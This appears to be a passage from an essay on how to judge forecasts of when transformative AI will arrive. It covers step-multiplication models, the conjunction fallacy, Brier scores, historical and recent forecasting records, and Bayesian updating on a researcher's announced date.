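The third method is to list everything that has to happen and multiply the probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, written for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. They set a high bar, requiring AI that does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and is already deployed on a large scale by 2043. They broke this into ten steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had succeeded. The last column below tests how sensitive the answer is by halving the chance of failure at every step.

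| Step | Their estimate | With half the chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 80% |
| AI learns new skills faster than people do | 40% | 70% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 58% |
| Companies mass-produce cheap, good robots | 60% | 80% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% | 73% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 85% |
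| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 95% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 85% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 95% |
| A depression doesn't derail progress | 95% | 97.5% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** | **12%** |

Somebody half as doubtful at each step would end up with a probability thirty times as high. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities "is almost fated to produce low odds", and wrote that a sceptic should ask whether theirs was fair.

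The usual objection to multiplying the chances of each step is that the steps are correlated. Suppose two steps each have a 50% chance. If they are independent, the chance of both is 25%, but if one breakthrough would achieve both, it is close to 50%. Multiplying is still correct as long as the second number is the chance of the second step in a world where the first has already happened, but such a world is hard to imagine. Someone estimating the chance of cheap robots by 2043 has to picture human-level AI already working on robotics, and can easily slip back into thinking about robotics as it is now.

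Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had avoided this mistake. They had assumed that a world on its way to transformative AGI would build chip factories and power stations much faster than today, but would also face higher risks of war and restrictive regulation, so the correlations don't all point the same way. The reply is reasonable, but their 16% for running costs depends partly on their doubt that AI would speed up progress in computer hardware much. Someone who disagreed would probably raise the figures for chip production and robots as well, and the product would rise very quickly.

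The choice of event matters at least as much. The researcher's completed guess was that one company would have a system that *could* double the rate of technological progress. That doesn't obviously require cheap robots, a massive expansion of chip production or running costs below $25 an hour. Without those three steps, the remaining estimates multiply to a probability of about 9% by 2043.

A list of steps can rule out a date if one of the steps can't be finished in time. If the researcher's system needed chip factories that take five years to build and that nobody had started, the end of 2029 would be too early, however good the software was. Without a step like that, the product of the steps' probabilities mostly reflects how many steps the author listed and how doubtful the author felt about each one.

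### Why many dates pass

Arrival by the end of 2029 isn't an unreasonable guess. The base rate implies a probability from under 1% to 17%, the coding trend reaches its threshold by then with most inputs, and no required step obviously takes too long. But the planner could say much the same about 2031, 2034 or 2040.

Suppose fifteen individual years pass the test, and the planner gives them a combined probability of 80%, leaving 20% for other years and never. Those years then average just over 5% each, so a three-year period such as 2027 to 2029 would average 16%, a little less than the 20% the planner started with.

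The planner could still give 40% to 2029 instead of 5%, and share the other 40% among the remaining fourteen years, but they would need a reason that applied to 2029 and not to the rest. Passing the tests can't be that reason, because all fifteen years passed.

Passing the test still makes a year more likely, because the probability assigned to years that fail moves to the remaining possibilities. Suppose the planner began with twenty candidate years at 4% each and five of them failed. The planner would then divide the 20% from those five proportionally among everything still possible, including years outside the original twenty and the possibility that transformative AI never arrives. Each of the remaining fifteen years would rise to 5%. That increase is too small to justify moving from "I can't see why it wouldn't happen in 2029" to "it will probably happen in 2029."

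### Why a named date feels more likely

People make that jump partly because they hear one date at a time, often with a story attached. Added detail makes a story feel more likely because it makes the story easier to imagine. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment in which one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. A second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The second group's estimates were about three times as high, although the two events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the *conjunction fallacy*.

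The researcher might say that a company will automate its programming in 2027, use thousands of AI researchers to redesign its training methods in 2028, and have transformative AI by the end of 2029. If the planner puts the chance of transformative AI by then at 20%, and thinks this route accounts for a quarter of that chance, the probability of the whole story is 5%. A detailed story can justify raising the probability of the *date* only if it describes a route that the planner had overlooked or thought impossible, and the planner should then be able to say what was new.

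A date can mislead even without a story attached. In *Privileging the Hypothesis* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and reasoning, imagines detectives in a large city who have no clues to a murder. One suggests considering whether a particular man did it. The detectives might then argue conscientiously about his motives and alibi, but they had no reason to single him out from the whole population. Most of the evidence they need is evidence that would narrow a million suspects to a few.

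The planner can guard against this by imagining that an equally reputable researcher had named 2030 to 2032 instead. The planner's original distribution gives those years 8%, 6% and 5%, or 19% in total, almost exactly as much as it gives the years up to the end of 2029. If that announcement would have led the planner to read about why 2030 to 2032 were special, some of the attention 2029 is getting comes from the fact that somebody named it.

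### Dates that looked ridiculous and weren't

People also dismiss dates that they should have given some probability. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) describes a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, forecast that such progress would come far sooner, and Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of AI companies' claims, called this "pure fantasy".

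In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The hypothesis dates from 1859 and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The researchers' median forecast was about 28 years too late.

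A simple base rate would have done better than "pure fantasy". The prizes date from 2000, so by the end of 2024 AI had gone 24 years without solving one of the problems. Laplace's rule then gives 2/27, or about 7%, for success by the end of 2026, which is low but far too high to ignore. Todd's own forecast was also 7%, for success by December 2027, and he calls it "woefully off". He had thought there might be a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

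Other forecasters also guessed too late, though by less. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or help substantially, by 2040. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, was stricter, requiring the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Its 17 forecasters had a median of December 2035, but they hadn't ruled out an early date, giving a 26.5% chance to one before 2030.

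More warnings came between the survey and the proof. Fortune (2026) reports that AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in mid-2025, and that an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős in May 2026. Someone who had started at 7% in 2025 could have raised that figure gradually, without the complete change of mind required of someone who had dismissed an early date as fantasy.

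Forecasters with early dates can make this mistake as well. Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's November 2026 report that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, with Kokotajlo's inputs, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Like the extrapolation for coding uplift, this one yields a date that deserves some probability but depends heavily on whether the trend continues.

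A date does not become more likely because critics laugh at it. The Riemann proof is memorable because it happened, and ridiculed predictions that failed are easy to forget. Mathematics may also be an unusually favourable field for AI, because a computer can check a proof step by step, and much of the work that would change civilisation has no such check. We would need forecasters' scored records to tell whether they tend to be early or late overall.

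## Checking whether the guesser is calibrated

The researcher in the invented case has a good reputation, but that doesn't settle how seriously the planner should take "by the end of 2029". People usually earn a reputation in AI by building systems or writing papers, which doesn't show that they are calibrated. Only a record of past forecasts can show that, and it has to be longer than most people expect.

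### What one outcome can show

Suppose forecaster A gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and forecaster B gives it 10%. If it hasn't arrived by January 2028, that is only weak evidence for B's probability over A's, though many people will say that B was right and A was wrong. A gave non-arrival a 50% chance and B gave it 90%, so the likelihood ratio in B's favour is 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. A planner who had thought the two forecasters equally likely to have the right probability would now put 64% on B and 36% on A.

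The planner would learn more from an arrival, because B's 10% is a bolder forecast than A's 50%. Arrival would favour A by a factor of 5 (0.5/0.1), and the same planner would then lean towards A by 83% to 17%.

Forecasters often score results like these with the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and a completely wrong one scores 1.

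| Outcome by the end of 2027 | A's score (50%) | B's score (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI doesn't arrive | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Transformative AI arrives | 0.25 | 0.81 |

The Brier score gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If someone believes that an event has probability q but announces p, their expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The (p − q)² term is a penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when p equals q. A researcher who believes 30% but announces 80% to get attention has an expected penalty of 0.25. The score requires a probability, so it can't be used on a forecast that gives only a year.

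A good average score takes more than calibration, because a forecaster can be calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose companies reach 20 out of 100 possible AI milestones in a year. A forecaster who gave each milestone a 20% chance was perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.16, where lower is better. Another forecaster gave 80% to 20 of the milestones, of which 16 happened, and 5% to the other 80, of which 4 happened. That forecaster was also perfectly calibrated, but has an average score of 0.07 and could have told the planner which milestones to prepare for.

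### Why a record needs about twenty questions

Suppose a researcher has made a series of forecasts at 90%, and the planner wants to know whether they really come true 90% of the time or only 70%. Each correct forecast favours 90% by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. Each miss favours 70% by 0.3/0.1, or 3. If the true figure is 70%, twenty questions should produce about 14 correct forecasts and 6 misses, and the likelihood ratio in favour of overconfidence is then:

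3⁶ × (0.7/0.9)¹⁴ ≈ 22

A planner who starts with even odds needs about 20 questions to reach 20-to-1 odds that the researcher is overconfident. Confirming that a researcher is calibrated takes about 26 questions on average. An intermediate result can leave the planner close to even odds, since 16 correct forecasts out of 20 favour overconfidence by only 1.5 to 1.

The questions also have to be independent. Twenty forecasts that AI will pass twenty different coding tests by December are close to a single forecast about how fast AI is getting better at coding. If progress speeds up, nearly all of them will come true together, which is little more evidence of the forecaster's skill than one correct forecast would be.

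A run of successes is weaker evidence if the planner heard of the researcher because of it than if the planner had picked the researcher in advance. Among 400 forecasters who are each right 70% of the time, about 14 will get at least 18 out of 20 right by luck, and journalists are more likely to interview those 14 than the other 386.

Transformative AI can arrive only once, so nobody will ever have twenty resolved forecasts of its arrival. The planner has to judge calibration from old predictions whose dates have passed and newer forecasts of smaller developments.

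### Early predictions of human-level AI

The most famous early predictions put the date far too soon. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do" (usually quoted from a 1965 reprint). In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years.

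Both examples are weaker than they look. Muehlhauser (2016), who checked the original sources for Open Philanthropy, found that Simon's next sentences describe jobs in which people would keep their greatest comparative advantage, including some problem-solving and face-to-face service, so it isn't clear that Simon was predicting human-level AI. Minsky denied the quotation as soon as it appeared and later called it "made up". The article that quoted him showed other signs of carelessness, such as giving Alan Turing's first name as Ronald.

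The mathematician I. J. Good is a better example because he gave dates repeatedly and in his own words. In 1962 he guessed that AI would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years. His date had moved sixteen years later in the space of eight years. He was unusual in giving a range, but no such machine had been built by 2004, when the range ended.

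Muehlhauser also found a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, whose forecasts were much more cautious than the famous quotations. About 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. The 50 years ended in 2022, so more than half guessed too early, though many of them were off by much less than Good was.

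After about 1973, few experts talked about human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, and by the 2000s many thought it was very distant or impossible. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) includes a poll from a 2006 conference marking fifty years since the Dartmouth workshop. Of the 123 participants who answered a question about the earliest that machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never". We don't yet know how wrong they were, but it is hard to find anyone working on AI today who is as sure.

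Müller and Bostrom's own survey, from 2012 and 2013, is better suited to scoring because it collected probabilities. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. The 10% date has passed without such a system. A calibrated forecaster's 10% dates should pass this way nine times out of ten, so this is hardly any evidence about whether the respondents were calibrated.

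Armstrong and Sotala's widely cited *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) concluded that AI experts are no better than anyone else at predicting when human-level AI will arrive. The paper reduced 95 published predictions to one date each and compared 62 labelled expert with 33 labelled non-expert. About 34% of the expert predictions and 39% of the non-expert predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. Fifteen predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern.

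But the comparison between experts and non-experts rests on a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column recording who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction *relied* on expert authority, so an AI researcher who backed a date with a model could count as a non-expert. Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree that this was an error, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by who had made them:

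| Who made the prediction | 10–25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups now look quite different, though the data are sparse. A planner may still come across the mistaken version, because Sarma and colleagues quoted it in their 2026 review for RAND. Even a correct finding that the groups gave the same dates couldn't have shown that experts are inaccurate, because both groups could be right.

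The tendency to place AI 10 to 25 years away remained after the correction in every group except "everyone else". That range is convenient because it is near enough to make the work seem important but too far away for anyone to check soon. The researcher's guess of three years is outside that range, so it could at least be proved wrong within a few years.

Two selection effects probably also make published dates too early on average. People who are optimistic about AI are more likely to become AI experts, and people are more likely to record a prediction if its date is near. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* estimates the first effect at less than a few decades and the second at less than one decade. These are loose upper limits, but both effects apply to a researcher who chose to announce a date.

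### Recent forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts of smaller, measurable steps have a different record. In 2016, 352 AI scientists predicted when AI would reach 32 specific milestones. In Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander compared their predictions with what had happened about six years later and concluded that overall they had got the pace "just right". Since then, most groups of forecasters have expected slower progress than actually occurred.

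The largest test of this is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions in 2022 about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

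| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If these four questions were independent, the results would favour the experts' probabilities over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. They aren't, since faster progress in language models would raise the results on all four. The planner should probably treat them as one or two surprises, which would favour the experts by roughly 3 to 1 or 10 to 1. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

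The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. So a planner can't explain the AI results by assuming that forecasters always expect too little change.

Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but still didn't clearly beat extending the trend. The simple rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The result still suggests asking anyone with a striking forecast how their past forecasts compared with extending the trend.

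People who pay close attention to AI did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people, mostly readers of the AI Digest newsletter, predicted the values of several measures at the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2030, so they roughly resemble the people whose date guesses planners hear.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
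|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (experts' baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
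| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good. Two were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The revenue forecast was low by nearly half. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey, but tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would still have given only $19 billion.

The same people gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and 65% for AI autonomy. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 someone would have got by answering 50% every time, although three questions are far too few to judge anybody by.

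Forecasts were cautious again in 2026. Between 20 April and 11 May, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. METR measures this "time horizon" by how long the tasks take human experts. It stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, 18 days after the survey opened, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's forecast for December and 18 minutes below the experts'.

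The panel's longer forecast also looks cautious. The median expert gave 2030 as the 50% date for a time horizon of eight hours, and the median superforecaster gave 2028. Sarma and colleagues report that time horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that rate, going from 3.1 hours to 8 (about 1.4 doublings) would take about ten months and happen in early 2027, so the experts were in effect predicting a sharp slowdown.

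Todd looked at the 18 months to October 2026 and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. He included his own misses, such as his August 2025 prediction that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It had reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Forecasters did better on the wider economy, where most correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment yet.

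Todd explains that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, so his forecasts were too low on several benchmarks at once, and they would have been too high on all of them if it had stopped. Most of the forecasts from this period depended on whether the acceleration would last, so they count as far fewer than twenty independent questions.

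### How the people with early dates have done

The heads of AI companies were the main exception to this caution. Todd found that what they said would happen in six months usually took six to eighteen months. That is better than their reputation, though an error of up to a factor of three isn't small. If the researcher's three years also stretched by a factor of one to three, transformative AI would arrive between the end of 2029 and the end of 2035. But Todd's rule of thumb is for claims about the next few months, and there isn't much reason to think a forecast of transformative AI would stretch by the same amount.

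*AI 2027* allows a more detailed test because it predicts intermediate events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compared the scenario's numbers for 2025 with what happened and estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. One of the worst misses was the best score on SWE-bench Verified, which was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion.

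They then used the pace to revise the date. The scenario has AI take over coding around the start of 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that would take 32 months (21/0.65), which moves the date to late 2027. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved the date to mid-2028.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to 70–90%. At 75%, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028. Part of the rise may come from a change in which predictions were graded. The new grading left out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which would include the SWE-bench miss, but it also left out some predictions about computing power, most of which had been on pace. Todd adds that the scenario underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026,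 when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

The authors are grading their own forecast, and some of the questions depend heavily on their judgment. They judged that AI speeds up AI research less than the scenario predicted, partly because they had lowered their estimate of the initial speedup. They also count public attention to AI as their largest error. Still, a forecast that was 10–30% too fast after sixteen months is a much better result than Good's. It is better still given that 2027 was the authors' most likely year and their medians were later.

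In early 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made one of the best-known guesses of this period. He wrote that AI would have the capabilities of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly no later than 2030. As of December 2026, AI has reached something like that level in mathematics, but it hasn't yet had the effects on the economy and security that Amodei expected from such a country. His guess could still come true in 2027.

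If transformative AI doesn't arrive by 2027, the size of his error will depend on what he meant by "possibly." A probability of 20% would give a Brier score of 0.04, while 60% would give 0.36. "Almost certainly no later than 2030" is a much bolder forecast. If it means 95%, a miss would give a score of 0.90. His wording draws attention to 2026 and 2027, but the 2030 forecast will be the stronger test of his calibration.

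### Whether a record carries over to an arrival date

It is unclear which way a planner should correct the researcher's date for these past errors. The predictions of Good and others in the 1960s suggest making it later, while the recent benchmarks suggest making it earlier. The early optimists were predicting human-level AI itself, decades ahead, whereas recent forecasters have mostly predicted test scores and revenue, a few years ahead at most. A forecaster could well be too cautious about test scores and too optimistic about when transformative AI will arrive, if high scores turn out to be less useful than people expect.

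Sarma and colleagues doubt that short-term forecasting records are much evidence of skill at predicting AGI dates. One reason is the lack of resolved cases. Another is that a person may be well calibrated on whether AI will score above 90% on a particular test by next year, but badly calibrated on when it will match human intelligence. They also think nobody knows whether AI researchers' knowledge of the technology matters more than superforecasters' skill at forecasting. In their table of signals, they rate specific timeline predictions "Low" for robustness and the general shift towards earlier dates "High". The "High" is for consistency and independence, not accuracy. It seems generous, because they acknowledge elsewhere that forecasters share social networks and can make the same mistakes.

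There is some evidence on their side. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how accurate people had been on the tournament's short-term questions and how likely they thought various long-term catastrophes were. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about as well on the 2025 questions as people who expected it later. (The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be luck.)

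Both findings show that people with accurate short-term forecasts disagree about the long term, so a planner can't choose between their views by comparing their scores. Neither finding shows that short-term skill is useless for long-term questions. A modest relationship between short-term accuracy and long-term forecasts would also be hard to detect with only a few dozen resolved questions, or about a dozen in Epoch AI's case.

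Epoch AI's review suggests why forecasting scores don't separate the two camps. Lifland and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away, disagree less about how fast benchmark scores will rise than about what those scores mean. If both gave a 70% chance that AI would reach some benchmark score by next December, the result couldn't favour either of them.

So the best reply to Sarma and colleagues is to score forecasts on questions where people with early and late dates do disagree. In the AI Futures Project's version of this, the forecaster describes in detail how events will lead to transformative AI, later checks whether and how fast events are following that path, and then adjusts the date. This should help the forecaster as well as the audience because, as Armstrong and Sotala explain, research on expert judgement finds that experts do best when they get quick feedback and can break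 a problem into parts. Someone who names a date decades away can get feedback much sooner by also naming six things that should happen in the next two years.

Suppose the researcher gives a 60% chance that an AI company will dismiss most of its programmers by the end of 2027 because AI does their work better, while someone who expects transformative AI in the 2040s gives it 15%. If it happens, the result favours the researcher by 4 to 1. If it doesn't, it favours the other person by 0.85/0.40, or about 2 to 1. The planner would learn more from a few independent questions like that than from twenty benchmark forecasts on which the two agreed.

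A record of good forecasts about how AI will automate programming still doesn't show that someone is right about what happens afterwards, which is where Tadepalli thinks people with late dates disagree. The planner has to guess how far skill at the first kind of forecast carries over to the second, and that guess can matter more than the forecaster's record.

Suppose that half of the people who are calibrated on short-term questions are also calibrated on arrival dates, compared with 30% of the people who aren't. A planner who hasn't seen the researcher's record, and thinks they are equally likely to be calibrated or not on short-term questions, should give a 40% chance that they are calibrated on arrival dates. If the researcher then produces twenty good independent forecasts, enough to make the planner 95% sure of their short-term calibration, that chance rises to 0.95 × 50% + 0.05 × 30%,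 or 49%. The increase is only nine percentage points because the planner assumed that short-term skill carries over weakly to arrival dates. With 80% and 10% in place of 50% and 30%, the same record would have raised the chance from 45% to about 77%.

Nobody has measured those percentages. The tournament's next large set of questions resolves in 2030, and the results will show whether people who were accurate over three years stay accurate over eight. On one of those questions, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and domain experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. When those questions resolve, the planner will already know whether the researcher was right about 2029.

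## Working out how far one guess should move your estimate

The researcher gave a date without a percentage, and nobody has a long enough record to show how well calibrated they are on arrival dates. The planner can still learn from the announcement by treating it as data, an approach Peter Morris set out in *Decision Analysis Expert Use* (1974). On his account, the decision maker starts from their own probability, asks how probable the expert's opinion was under each hypothesis, and then applies Bayes' rule.

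For the planner, that means putting numbers on the two probabilities that make up the announcement's likelihood ratio.

### The same announcement from three speakers

| Speaker | Chance of saying it if arrival by 2029 is coming | Chance of saying it if not | Likelihood ratio | The planner's 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company head who says "within three years" every year | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.06 | 21% |
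| The researcher in the invented case | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 27% |
| A sceptic who has long argued that AI is decades away | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4 | 50% |

For the researcher, the odds are 1/4 × 0.60/0.40 = 0.375 to 1, or a probability of 27%. The sceptic is the least likely of the three to make the announcement if it is true, but the sceptic's announcement is still the strongest evidence because the sceptic would so rarely make it if it were false.

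A planner can check such numbers by asking what they would have concluded if the announcement had never come. The researcher had a 40% chance of not making it if arrival by 2029 was coming and a 60% chance if it wasn't, so its absence would have had a ratio of 2/3 and lowered the planner's 20% to 14%. Someone who raises their estimate whenever a researcher names an early date, but never lowers it when researchers don't, will drift upwards whatever happens. (Silence from the company head would also lower the estimate to 14%, since 0.10/0.15 is 2/3 as well. When somebody makes the same prediction every year, the year they stop is the informative one.)

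The planner settles on 0.6 and 0.4 for the researcher, which gives a 27% chance of arrival by the end of 2029. The planner then divides the other 73% in the old proportions, assigning 32% to 2030–2036 and 41% to later or never. In the planner's year-by-year table, the median moves from 2035 to 2034, and the 80% interval changes from 2028–2080 to 2028–2078.

Keeping the old proportions makes the simplifying assumption that the researcher was equally likely to name 2029 whether transformative AI was due in 2031 or in 2061. If it is due in 2031, the technology probably looks promising already, and researchers will be more tempted to name a date that is slightly too early. Suppose the chance of the announcement was 0.5 if arrival was due in 2030–2036 and about 0.32 if it was due later or never. The planner's probability of arrival by the end of 2029 would still be 27%, but the probability of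 arrival in 2030–2036 would *rise* from 35% to 40%. So a guess can be too early and still be decent evidence that the event is fairly close.

Nobody can measure these probabilities, so the planner should also try other values. A ratio of 1.2 would give 23%, and a ratio of 2 would give 33%. Anyone who moves from 20% to 50% because of one announcement is assuming that the researcher was four times as likely to make it if it was true as if it was false, and should be able to explain why.

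### What sets the ratio

A simple model shows where the researcher's 0.6 and 0.4 could come from. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the researcher has private information that settles whether transformative AI will arrive by 2029, and in that case names 2029 only if it will. Otherwise the researcher speaks from general optimism and names 2029 half the time, whether or not it will arrive by then. The chance that the researcher names 2029 is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 if transformative AI will arrive by 2029, and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 if it won't. Probably nobody has information that decisive, but a larger chance of weaker information could produce the same ratio.

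People inside AI companies see some things early, as Anthropic's staff did with the Mythos Preview model, but a lead of weeks or even months is a modest advantage on a question about the next three years. If the researcher publishes the measurements behind the date, the planner should update on those measurements, and the announcement then adds only the researcher's judgement about what they mean.

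An incentive to name early dates makes the announcement more likely in both cases, which moves the ratio closer to 1. If the researcher in the model had a reason to name 2029 and did so 90% of the time when uninformed, instead of half, the two probabilities would be 0.92 and 0.72. The planner's estimate would then be 24% instead of 27%.

Such an incentive can be commercial. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as a $1 trillion public company, and an early date makes that kind of company's products sound more important to investors and recruits. Campaigners who want governments to act also have an incentive, because they will get more attention by predicting 2029 than 2045. These incentives can sway people without making them dishonest, since people tend to find convenient conclusions convincing. A company that fears regulation, however, has a reason to play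 down early arrival, and an employee's guess of 2029 is better evidence when it goes against the employer's wishes than when it repeats the company's usual message.

The size of the move also depends on how the planner came to hear the guess, because journalists and readers pass on surprising dates and ignore dull ones. Suppose there are 100 comparable researchers, and each has a 3% chance of announcing 2029 this year if that date is right and a 2% chance if it is wrong, a ratio of 1.5. If the planner had picked one of them in advance and that person announced 2029, the planner should move to 27%, as before.

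But if the planner would have heard about it whichever of the 100 researchers had spoken, they know only that at least one did. If the researchers speak independently, the chance of at least one speaking is about 95% if 2029 is right and 87% if it is wrong. The ratio is only 1.1, so the planner should move their estimate to about 22%. The 27% estimate therefore applies only if the planner was already following this researcher. A planner who wants to learn more from announcements could choose twenty people beforehand and track them all, including those who never name a date.

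### Knowledge and selection at Anthropic

Knowledge and selection are hard to separate even in a large survey. In August 2026 Anthropic asked its staff and a sample of American adults when AI would be able to do various tasks as well as a skilled professional. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff who responded and 39% of the adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

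Both figures are shares of people, not probabilities. If every employee had thought there was a 60% chance it would arrive by 2030, all of them could have said they expected it by then.

The two surveys also used different methods. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the report, the 1,334 staff answered an unweighted internal poll. The 10,980 adults belonged to an opt-in online panel, and the pollster weighted their answers to match the population. Depending on the question, 12–21% of the adults answered "don't know", and the analysis excluded those answers. Staff could skip questions but had no "don't know" option.

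These differences can't explain most of the gap. Suppose 21% of the adults answered "don't know" to the Nobel question and all of them would otherwise have said yes. The public figure would then have been 52%, still 39 points below the staff's. When the pollster asked a new sample in September, the figure was 44%.

There is some evidence that the staff know more. They use AI far more heavily than most people. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August AI agents there were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Sacher and colleagues found that 59% of staff thought AI cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of adults who use AI at work.

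However, Park notes that the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do. If inside information about current systems explained the gap, the staff should have rated those systems much more highly. They might still have known more about how quickly the systems were improving, but a forecast about 2030 also depends on whether the improvement will continue, and people can believe that it will before they join an AI company.

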